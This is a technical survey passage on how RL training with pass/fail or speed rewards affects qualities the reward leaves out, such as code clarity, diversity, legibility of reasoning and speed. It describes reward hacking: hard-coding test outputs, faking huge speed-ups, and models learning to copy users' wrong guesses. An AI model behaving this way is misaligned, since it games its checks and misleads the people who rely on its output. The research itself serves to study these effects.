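GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most about 0.5 for a pass/fail reward. Each extra pass therefore counts at least double relative to the penalty, and the break-even point for the cut from 50% to 10% drops from 1.5 points to about 0.7 or less.

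The KL penalty for reducing a quality also does not depend on how much anyone values that quality. If the share of programs that check their input starts out equal to the share that open with a comment, halving either share adds the same penalty.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) states a bound on how far the optimum can move for any reward of limited size. For rewards between 0 and 1, no program's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(1/β), and the same goes for the share of any group of programs. At β = 0.04 the factor is about 72 billion, and at 0.001 it is a number with 435 digits. These factors are so large that a quality with an ordinary default share could rise to nearly 100% or fall to nearly zero within the bound. For a pass/fail reward, the ideal optimum gives a much tighter limit. A passing program becomes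 more likely by a factor of p′/p, which is 4.5 in the example where the pass rate rises from 20% to 90%.

### Rewards without a ceiling

A KL penalty can fail far more badly when the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error.

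Everything depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target M and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence from the reference model below ε. The construction goes like this:

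1. Choose a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t, and leave the other outputs in their old proportions.
3. These rare outputs alone now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, whatever t is.
4. As t increases, the model needs them less and less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

For example, let the chance of a reward above t be 1/t² and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, the model has to produce extreme outputs 1% of the time instead of once in a million, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it has to produce them once in 100,000 attempts, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. The average reward is above 10 in both cases.

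If V is light-tailed, the extreme rewards come from the errors, so a policy of this kind can score arbitrarily high while its outputs are no better on average than the reference model's. When V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value instead grows without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, and the rewards appeared mostly light-tailed.

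A pass/fail reward doesn't meet the theorem's premise, because the construction needs rare outputs with enormous rewards and no program can earn more than 1. A program that appears once in 1,000 attempts can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. The pass rate therefore can't rise much without a substantial change in the distribution, and going from 20% to 90% takes at least 1.15 nats. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but the bound has to apply to each output, because bounding only the average reward leaves the problem in place. A developer who added a program's raw speed-up to its reward would remove the bound, and a program that faked a millionfold speed-up could then outweigh thousands of honest ones.

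A ceiling doesn't stop ordinary cheating. Suppose that on a hard problem the reference model writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts and hard-codes the expected outputs once in 1,000. At β = 0.04 the optimal model passes almost every time. The penalty preserves the exact mix among passing programs, so 10 out of 11 are still hard-coded, but hard-coding has risen from 0.1% to 91% of all outputs.

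### When the penalty is zero or nearly zero

At β = 0 the objective is just the pass rate. Dymetman points out that every distribution over passing programs then scores 1. A model that always writes the same tangled but passing program scores the same as one that keeps the reference model's full variety of correct solutions, so the algorithm and the starting point, rather than the objective, determine what happens to an omitted quality.

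In theory, as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its failing programs removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all the distributions that always pass, this one is closest to the reference model. Its divergence is −log p, where p is the reference model's pass rate, or 1.6 nats when p is 20%. Distributions that always pass all earn the same reward, so even a tiny β is enough to favour the filtered model over the others.

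However, a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and then a small β can have nearly the opposite effect. Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three symbols drawn from an alphabet of three. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 strings pass. The trained model's one limitation is that it chooses the last symbol based on the middle one alone. It can't copy the first symbol directly, so it can pass reliably only by sticking to a few strings.

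At β = 0.5 the model still spreads its output over about 19 strings. At 0.2 it puts 97% of its output on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, and at 0.1 it puts 97% on one of them. Six passing strings that make up about 49% of the filtered model's output have almost disappeared. The same handicapped model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only by passing less often. Removing the handicap didn't fully solve the problem. Training at a small β still collapsed when it started from the reference model, though it collapsed less when it started from a solution for a moderate β.

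*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a toy problem with 100 possible actions in four blocks, two of which earn the reward. GRPO kept both rewarded blocks in use at every β above zero. The model could easily represent the ideal answer, which probably explains why the result differs from that of Dymetman's more limited model. A code model probably falls between the two. It can easily mix two styles on one prompt, but it may not be able to separate correct fast programs from buggy ones before writing them.

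### Recipes that leave the penalty out

*DAPO* dropped the penalty in March 2025, and other recipes followed. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, dropped it that July. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO by default, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches. The argument that a model learning to reason has to move far from its starting point anyway may be good enough for mathematics, where the answer is nearly all that people want, but it is weaker for code, because the user keeps the whole program.

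Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept a KL penalty in all their runs on a path-finding task, but they note that others often omit it. They add that training starts from the reference model and rarely runs to convergence, so the trained model usually stays fairly close to the reference model even without the penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without the KL penalty in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained image-and-text models on five tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The results for a model with 4 billion parameters were as follows.

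| Average accuracy over the five tasks | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right after training on each task | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| After the whole sequence | 52.2% | 48.5% |

On this model, the penalty did little harm and preserved almost four points of earlier learning. But across the three model sizes they tried, it always reduced accuracy on new tasks and didn't consistently improve the final result. They also name GSPO, a 2025 relative of GRPO, as another method that dropped the penalty so that models could learn more.

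### Whether training stays close by itself

Leaving out the penalty would matter less if reinforcement learning stayed near the reference model anyway. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the many ways of solving a new task, reinforcement learning tends to end at one with a small KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end at any distance from it.

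They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used SFT, and the others used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared accuracy on the new task with accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task while leaving old abilities nearly unchanged, whereas the improvement from SFT came with substantial losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

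To find out why, they built a problem small enough to train a network on to completion. A simple network learned to classify pictures of clothing and of handwritten digits, and was then trained to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, so many different distributions of answers were perfect. When they plotted forgetting of the clothing task against divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, the results followed a single curve whichever training method they used. That curve explained 96% of the variation, and the same kind of curve explained 71% in the language models.

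Two further experiments suggest that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm. In the digit problem, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfect answers were closest to the original network's and used SFT to train a network on them. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. On the science questions, a method that trained on the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, whereas a method that learned from both good and bad answers written by others resembled SFT. On this account, sampling from the model itself protects old behaviour.

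The results concern omitted qualities only indirectly. HumanEval, one of the benchmarks for old abilities, scores solutions to programming problems by whether they pass tests, so a model could keep its score even if its programs became slower or less secure.

They prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass/fail reward without a penalty converges to the always-passing distribution closest to the starting model. If the model can represent every distribution, this is Dymetman's filtered model, so every quality keeps its share among passing programs even at β = 0. The proof treats each round of training as keeping the samples that pass and then refitting the model to them. Refitting reproduces the proportions of the samples, so the earlier ratio of four tangled passing programs to one clear one would not change.

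Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. They assume that the model gives each type of solution a separate adjustable score, and that each update moves the scores a little. Under these assumptions, the correct type that was most common at the start eventually replaces the other correct types. If tangled programs start out more common than clear ones, the clear ones disappear. The two results conflict because they assume different updates. GRPO takes small gradient steps and doesn't refit the model to its passing samples, so *Rate or Fate?* matches it more closely in that respect, though shared parameters and early stopping may prevent a complete takeover. The theorem in *RL's Razor* therefore can't guarantee that a minority style survives.

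To measure the gap between theory and practice, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) defines the "Razor policy" as the distribution closest to the reference model among those with a given success rate. A trained model's excess drift is its divergence from the reference model beyond that minimum. By Dymetman's identities, for a pass/fail reward on one prompt, this excess equals the divergence between the trained model and the ideal optimum with the same pass rate. Pinsker's inequality then implies that any quality's overall share can differ from its share at that optimum by at most the square root of half the excess. An excess of 0.01 nats allows a gap of 7 percentage points, and an excess of 0.5 nats allows 50. In practice the limit will often be loose, because the excess also includes every harmless change in how a model words its reasoning.

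*Denser ≠ Better* uses the idea to show that sampling from the model itself isn't enough to keep drift minimal. It examines self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a correct solution, grades the model's own attempts token by token. The targets come from this better-informed copy and generally differ from the Razor policy, which causes excess drift and, if the link between drift and forgetting holds, more forgetting. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a related drawback, which is that self-distillation favours correct solutions that resemble the ones the model already writes most often.

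The link between divergence and forgetting is less certain than the 96% suggests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which appeared at about the same time, also found that GRPO moves the model less and causes less forgetting than SFT. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

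Luo and colleagues object more strongly. They suspected that earlier benchmarks were too easy or too familiar to the models, so they trained on a sequence of five recent tasks on which the models did poorly at first. As in *RL's Razor*, models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but they still forgot a lot. From the end of each task's training to the end of the sequence, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points with GRPO without a penalty and 22 points with SFT. On 11 outside benchmarks, the model averaged 59.5% before training, 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on only one new task, so the longer sequence may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

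Both GRPO's penalty and the measurements in *RL's Razor* compare the two models on prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that the divergence on an old task's own prompts limits the loss on that task. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two sets of prompts are similar. A developer who trains a model on programming contests could therefore measure very little drift there while the model's web applications become less secure. Luo and colleagues' remedy, which needs no old data, finds the parameters that moved most during earlier training and discourages further changes to them. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model finished the sequence at 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods.

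## Experiments that track unrewarded traits during training

KL divergence combines every change in a model's output into one number, so it can't show whether comments became rarer or input checks disappeared. To find out, researchers choose a trait, measure it before and after each update, and ask why it changed. Soubki and colleagues do this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes.

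### The Price equation

Let s(x, a) be the score of answer a to prompt x on some trait. For comments, the score could be 1 if a program contains any and 0 if not. The trait level T is the average score over the prompts and the model's answers to them. An update changes the probability of each prompt–answer pair from Pr_t to Pr_{t+1}, and the ratio of the two is the pair's weight, ω = Pr_{t+1}/Pr_t. The change in the trait level then follows in three steps:

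1. The average of ω under the old distribution is 1, because multiplying each old probability by its ω gives the new probabilities, which sum to 1.
2. For the same reason, the new trait level is the old average of ω × s, or E[ωs].
3. The change is therefore E[ωs] − E[s]. Since E[ω] = 1, this equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the definition of a covariance.

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

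Suppose 30% of a model's programs contain comments, and an update multiplies the probability of each commented program by 1.14 and of each uncommented one by 0.94. The share of programs with comments rises to 0.3 × 1.14 = 0.342, or 34.2%. The covariance between having comments and the multiplier is 0.342 − 0.3 = 0.042, which equals the rise of 4.2 percentage points.

The full equation has a second term, E[ωΔs], for traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same. This term is zero for most qualities of code, because a given program has the same comments and security holes whichever version of the model wrote it. It matters for signals inside the network, which training can change even when the text stays the same.

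In the equation, reward affects the trait only through ω. In the simplest case, an update multiplies each answer's probability by ω ≈ 1 + ηA, where A is the answer's advantage and η is a small step size. The trait then changes by about η Cov(A, s), so it grows if it is more common among answers with high advantage. A real network departs from this because raising the probability of one answer also changes the probability of similar answers.

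### Three tests

The first test was the simulation described earlier, in which an unrewarded trait rose or fell depending on its correlation with answer quality. Training ran for 2,000 updates without a KL penalty. There were only 8,192 prompt–answer pairs, so Soubki and colleagues could calculate the covariance exactly, and its running total matched the trait's path. When they instead estimated the covariance from at least 64 sampled answers per update, the estimated total change was within about half a percentage point of the true one.

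The second test used a real language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a user's guess at the answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no guesses. After training, Soubki and colleagues gave the models 512 questions with wrong guesses. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong option. The measure is 0 if the guess has no influence and 1 if the model always copies it.

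After 100 updates, models trained with guesses that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong guess. For models trained with guesses that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no guesses, the measure of this behavior stayed near zero. (With four options, 25% is chance.) The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because the reward does not include agreement with the user. It is closer to sacrifice, since copying a guess that is usually right earns reward. The model had at most 16 tokens for its answer, which left little room for reasoning and probably made copying the better strategy. A coding agent trained on repositories where the existing code is nearly always right might likewise learn to trust it without question.

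The third test tracked 15 traits inside Qwen3.5-2B as it trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Soubki and colleagues picked the 15 by their correlation with reward before training. Five had correlations of 0.25 to 0.27, five had correlations of −0.37 to −0.40, and five controls were close to zero. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so that each feature's score for a given text stayed fixed.

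Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally rose, the negatively correlated ones fell, and the controls ended near where they began. For the ten correlated features, the estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.02. Most of the movement happened in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept rising, from 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few.

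In a second version, which trained all the layers, the equation's second term became important. On average it was 55% as large as the observed change for the positively correlated features, but only 2% as large for the negatively correlated ones. One feature fell over the first three updates in all three runs. The shift in the model's answers would have raised it, but a larger change in the network's internal representation of those answers lowered it. In one run, the shift in answers lowered a control feature by 0.14, a bigger change than it produced in two of the five positively correlated features. So a trait can change during training even if it is uncorrelated with reward at the start.

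The correlation of 0.98 shows that a few hundred sampled answers are enough to measure the covariance. It isn't strong support for a theory of training, because the equation follows from the definitions and would hold equally well for an update that altered the weights at random. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting that can't forecast a training run. Their results on direction are more informative, because a feature's correlation with reward before training generally indicated whether it would increase or decrease.

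### Forecasts from the first step

A forecast needs a rule that connects ω to reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives one in its growth equation, where π is a behaviour's share of the attempts and g is its reward advantage. The equation follows if log-weight grows with share times mean advantage. Attempts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of (1 − π)g, and the alternatives have −πg. The behaviour's log-weight therefore rises by κηπ(1 − π)g and that of the alternatives falls by the same amount, so the log-odds change by 2κηgπ(1 − π).

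The factor π(1 − π) makes very rare and nearly universal behaviours slow to change. At a share of 1% or 99%, the log-odds move about 25 times more slowly than at 50%, and the share moves over 600 times more slowly. A model that checks its input in 99% of programs could therefore lose the habit slowly at first, even if the checks lower its reward, and then much faster once the share has fallen. Almost no decline in a short run would be weak evidence that the habit will last.

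To make a forecast, Reflection's engineers score a few dozen groups of attempts before training begins. They use these scores to get the behaviour's initial share and its g under the planned reward, and they take the constant κη from a single earlier run. They first applied the method to the reward itself, which should rise at a rate of κη times the standard deviation of reward within groups. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, which accounts for 62% of the variation. A simpler forecast, based only on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, had a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for 21%.

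The 318 runs, though, test forecasts of rewarded components, not of qualities the reward omits. The forecasts of whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink are more relevant, but the evidence for them is thinner. The engineers plot predicted frequencies against observed ones but don't report how many forecasts were right. They used the forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that suppressed template-heavy answers.

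Two other episodes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* suggest where such forecasts could fail. In the first, some training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model started asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. Measuring g on those conversations alone might not have predicted this, because training on other tasks caused it. Penalties for unnecessary questions reduced the problem. In the second, the engineers made the reasoning in their fine-tuning examples more concise. The new model started reinforcement learning with the same conversation score as the old one but, to their surprise, improved much faster with the same recipe. A trait's starting level is evidently not enough to predict how it will change. A difference in the spread of rewards might explain the result, but the engineers don't say whether it did.

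The sign of g depends on both the trait and the training setup. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. An attempt that hits the token limit before giving an answer gets no reward, however good its reasoning. Models trained with a short limit learned to write shorter reasoning, and models trained with a long limit tended to write longer reasoning, although both were rewarded for correct answers. In a separate run on an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution. Accuracy did not change on the problems that the model finished both before and after training, so this hesitation apparently contributed little to those answers. By the same logic, a tight token limit could discourage comments and defensive checks in code even without an explicit length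 penalty.

A forecast from step 0 also goes out of date, because g changes as the model does. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) measured how quickly this can happen when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. It ranked six variants of a training run by the predicted change in "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality. Over steps 20 to 30 the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual one, but late in training the ranking reversed. In a replication, the early rank correlation for another of the study's measures was 1.00, and the late ranking reversed again. Three genuine upgrades of the reward model did not produce a reversal.

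The equation cannot create a behaviour, because a behaviour whose share is zero stays at zero. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) will become detectable, models training with one term that amplifies or suppresses existing tendencies and another that adds new ones. It fits both terms to completed runs, then simulates a new training recipe many times to get a range of likely onset dates. Reflection dealt with the same limit in practice, since its model rarely abstained when it could not answer a factual question correctly. The engineers first fine-tuned the model on examples, about two-thirds of which were abstentions, and only then rewarded it for abstaining.

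### Why the more common of two good answers wins

The narrowing described earlier, in which a common style crowds out an equally rewarded rare one, is easiest to derive for a softmax policy. Each possible output i has its own adjustable score, or logit, ℓᵢ, and a probability πᵢ proportional to e^ℓᵢ. Let rᵢ be the output's reward and J the average reward. Differentiating J gives the direction in which training moves each logit:

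$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

For two outputs with the same reward r, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d(\ell_1-\ell_2)}{dt}=\eta\,(r-J)(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

As long as some attempts fail, a passing output has an above-average reward, so r − J is positive. The gap between the logits of the two passing outputs then grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. Both earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more probable one more often because the model samples it more often. The gap stops growing only if the two are equally probable or every attempt passes.

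The earlier example had 40% tangled passing programs, 10% clear passing programs and 50% failures. The table shows how those shares change under these equations, with each category treated as a single output.

| Pass rate | Clear, of passing programs | Clear, of all programs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 20% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 15% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 9% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 3% | 3.2% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1.1% |

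Clear programs nearly disappear, even though they pass every test and their clarity doesn't lower the reward. Their share of all programs rises slightly at first because failing programs are disappearing too, so a developer who tracked only that share would notice the decline late. The KL-regularised optimum, by contrast, would keep clear programs at 20% of passing ones at every pass rate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with large groups it changes only how fast the model moves through the stages in the table.

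This also qualifies the idea that a behaviour without a reward advantage stays equally common during training. The idea holds if programs either show the behaviour or don't, and both groups earn the same average reward. When failing programs form a third group, clear programs start with an advantage over the average alternative, but they still become less common relative to tangled programs that pass equally often.

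In a real network, the result depends on whether training reinforces the tangled programs as a group or individually. Suppose the tangled 40% consists of 400 different programs at 0.1% each, while the clear 10% is one standard solution. If each program had its own logit, the clear solution would take over instead, because it would be by far the most common single output. Networks share parameters between similar programs, so reinforcing one tangled program probably makes others more likely too, but the equation doesn't show how strong that effect is. Narrowing could still make code cleaner where the clean solution is the conventional one.

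Small groups make rare habits even less likely to be reinforced. A habit that appears in 1% of attempts is absent from about 92% of groups of eight, and in those groups training can only reinforce programs without it.

There is indirect evidence of narrowing in deployed models. Yang cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning raises the chance of success on a single attempt, while the original model does better when each gets hundreds of attempts and needs to succeed only once. Some later researchers attribute this to the reinforcement of answers that were already likely, and others to rare successes dropping out of small groups. In Yang's own comparison, problems the original model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points of the gain on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. If code models behave similarly, most of their good habits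 must come from the reference model, and reinforcement learning can lose the rarer ones more easily than it can produce replacements. However, these studies measure which problems a model can solve, not the style of its solutions.

### Language drift

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the usual reward checks only the answer. It therefore leaves out whether people can follow the steps, which matters for safety because developers read them to see what a model is trying to do. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove that the steps are at risk of becoming harder to follow.

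They define language drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x))\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, z the reasoning, y the answer, and P_HL the distribution of human writing. The paper represents an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run as any sequence whose fit to the training examples never gets worse.

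Theorem 1 states that drift in an RLVR run has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the most likely correct answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but it pushes the probability of all ordinary reasoning towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit. Theorem 2 states that drift in an SFT run has a finite limit, because a model that gave the training examples almost no probability would fit them worse. The limit may be enormous, since it depends on the largest ratio between the probability of any text in human writing and its probability in the training data.

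Theorem 1 shows that the reward *permits* illegible reasoning, but not that training produces it, because gradient updates may not follow the imagined sequence of models. Sullivan and Koller accept this, and note that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, which makes illegible reasoning less likely. The theorem describes neglect, in the terms used for code.

Theorem 3 is the stronger claim that limiting drift limits reward, which would amount to sacrifice. The proof shows that raising any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. The optimal model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so every other answer has a probability of zero. Human writing sometimes contains those other answers, so the optimal model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the optimal model into the best model within a given limit raises the reward, so the mixture's drift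 must exceed that limit.

The definition's weakness is that it counts the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right half the time, and a model gets it right 99% of the time by writing exactly what a person who reached the same answer would have written. The model's reasoning is ordinary human prose, but its drift is 1.6 nats, entirely because it is right more often than people are. At 99.99% accuracy the drift is 3.9 nats, and it approaches infinity as the error rate approaches zero.

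Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers, but maintain that this still counts as drift. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model with unchanged reasoning would have to follow wrong steps with right answers, so the steps would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead write the correct human solutions more often. Such solutions exist in P_HL because the proof assumes that every combination of reasoning and answer has a nonzero probability in human writing. Theorem 3 therefore shows that a model can't match the human distribution and also outperform it, which is a much weaker result than a trade-off between accuracy and legibility. Sullivan and Koller note that DeepSeek-R1 performed worse with a language-consistency reward, which they consider consistent with their theorem, but they did not test Theorem 3.

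Their experiments address a different hypothesis, that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour rather than just bring out what it can already do. They trained three small models on GSM8K with SFT and with DAPO's variant of GRPO, five times each. To measure legibility, they cut each solution off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The table subtracts the SFT score from the RLVR score, so a negative number means the SFT model's reasoning was easier to follow.

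| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The first row counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models often kept writing and invented further questions. Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterward, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Its reasoning was practically as legible after RLVR as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT.

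The pattern fits the hypothesis, but with three models and one dataset there are other explanations. Qwen was also the most capable of the three, and a weak model's reasoning may be hard to follow because it is confused. More importantly for the question of neglect or sacrifice, Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with SFT and not with the untrained model, so the comparison alone can't show that RLVR made anything worse. SFT used worked solutions written for people to read, and it may have made the reasoning clearer while RLVR left it near its default.

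Another test replaced the three outside readers with models from the other runs of the same kind. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at following one another than their SFT counterparts, which suggests that each run had developed its own peculiarities. If the reward consistently favored one way of writing, it should push all the runs in the same direction. The differences between runs look more like random drift in a quality the reward doesn't constrain, although they could also arise if several ways of writing were equally rewarded.

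## Experiments that add speed, quality or security to a code model's reward

The direct test for slack is to train the same model twice, once with only tests in the reward and once with the omitted quality added, and compare the pass rates. Measuring that quality in the starting model also shows whether training with the tests-only reward changed it.

The result also depends on the weight of the added term. A light weight may change nothing. With a very heavy one, training first improves the added quality as far as it can without lowering the pass rate, then starts to lower the pass rate to improve that quality further.

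### Speed

In their main experiment, Jing and colleagues added a reward for speed. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six languages. In each task, the model is given a working but slow program, the baseline, and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark also includes an expert's fast version, which the model never sees.

The reward has two stages. A failed program earns between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether it contains no usable code, doesn't compile, crashes or gives a wrong answer. A correct program earns

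$$R=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{T_b-T_c}{T_b-T_r},\,0,\,1\right)+0.16\,[T_c<T_b]+0.10\,[T_c\le T_r]$$

where T_c is its runtime, T_b the baseline's and T_r the expert version's. The clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, and each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert version 2 and the model's program 6, the program closes half the gap and earns 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. No correct program earns less than 0.15.

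These numbers give correctness alone very little weight. A correct program as slow as the baseline earns only 0.05 more than a wrong one, while a program that matches the expert earns 1.26. Attempting expert-level code would therefore earn more on average than writing correct code at baseline speed, even if the attempt worked only 5% of the time. If fast code were much harder to get right on these tasks, training on this reward should have lowered the pass rate.

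In the main run, the model solved 54.6% of the 306 test tasks, compared with 50.0% after correctness-only training. The table gives the counts for every version that Jing and colleagues trained.

| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and faster than the baseline | No faster, of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34 | 25 | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 36.6% |
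| Full staged reward | 167 | 142 | 15.0% |
| Staged, with GPT-5.4's runtimes in place of the expert's | 154 | 131 | 14.9% |
| Staged, no bonus for beating the baseline | 124 | 98 | 21.0% |
| Staged, no bonus for matching the expert | 122 | 95 | 22.1% |
| Staged, no credit for progress by failed programs | 121 | 95 | 21.5% |
| Runtime only | 116 | 97 | 16.4% |

The rise under correctness-only training is too uncertain to interpret, but the gap between 36.6% and 15.0% is much more certain, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 31 points. Differences in which tasks the models solved can't explain the whole gap. On the 133 tasks that both the correctness-only model and the fully speed-trained model solved, the published counts imply that at least 36 of the correctness-only model's programs were slow, compared with at most 25 of the speed-trained model's.

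The interval is still too narrow, because it treats the tasks as independent. Many are variants of one another, and 141 of the speed-trained model's 167 correct programs come from ten families of tasks. Of its 25 slow programs, 11 come from a single family, in which the programs build histograms in Go.

It is harder to judge whether rewarding speed reduced the number of tasks solved. The correctness-only reward gave failed programs no credit for progress, so its closest counterpart is the staged reward without that credit. That version solved 32 fewer tasks, a difference of ten points, but chance differences between runs may well be that large. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, all with the same random seed, and they caution that the results can't establish which components are necessary. The version that lacked only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert solved 45 fewer tasks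 than the version with the full reward, and it's hard to see how so small a change could do that. The slow share is more consistent, at between 15% and 22% in all six versions that rewarded speed.

The runtime-only and correctness-only versions each produced 97 fast, correct programs, but the runtime-only version produced 37 fewer slow, correct ones. The lack of extra fast programs doesn't necessarily mean that the model had reached a limit, since runtime is a poor training signal while most programs fail. Kadam quotes a study of such rewards in which timing noise, rare successes and unstable GRPO updates were enough to make training fail.

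Every version, including the correctness-only one, had a prompt that told the model to make the program run as fast as possible and showed it the baseline's code. The experiment therefore measures how well a model follows a request for speed when speed isn't part of its reward, which may differ from how fast its code is without such a request. A model could also pass easily by returning the baseline nearly unchanged, but the correctness-only model can't have relied on this much, because it failed half the tasks. Jing and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones frozen, but they don't give a KL coefficient, so readers can't calculate how much a KL penalty preserved the model's default behavior.

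They also tested eight other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Depending on the model, 13% to 25% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline. GPT-5.4 solved 78% of the tasks with a slow share of 19%. Developers don't publish the rewards behind these models, but a model can evidently become good at passing these tests without a slow share as high as 37%.

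The speed gain carried over only weakly to EffiBench-X, a benchmark that shares no tasks with the training set, and correctness there hardly changed. On problems that both models solved, the speed-trained model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the starting model's and were faster in 57.9% of the comparisons. The versions with one component removed were 0.3% to 2.9% slower than the starting model, so the 3.9% gain could be partly luck.

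### A general quality score

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, added to the reward a single score for maintainability, security, performance and reliability. They combined existing static analysers, which inspect code without running it, with checks of their own. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and if the weights sum to W, the score is 1/(1 + W). Code with no findings scores 1, and code with one low-severity finding, which has a weight of 1, scores 0.5. The weights in the overall reward were 0.2 for format, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality, and the KL coefficient was 0.001.

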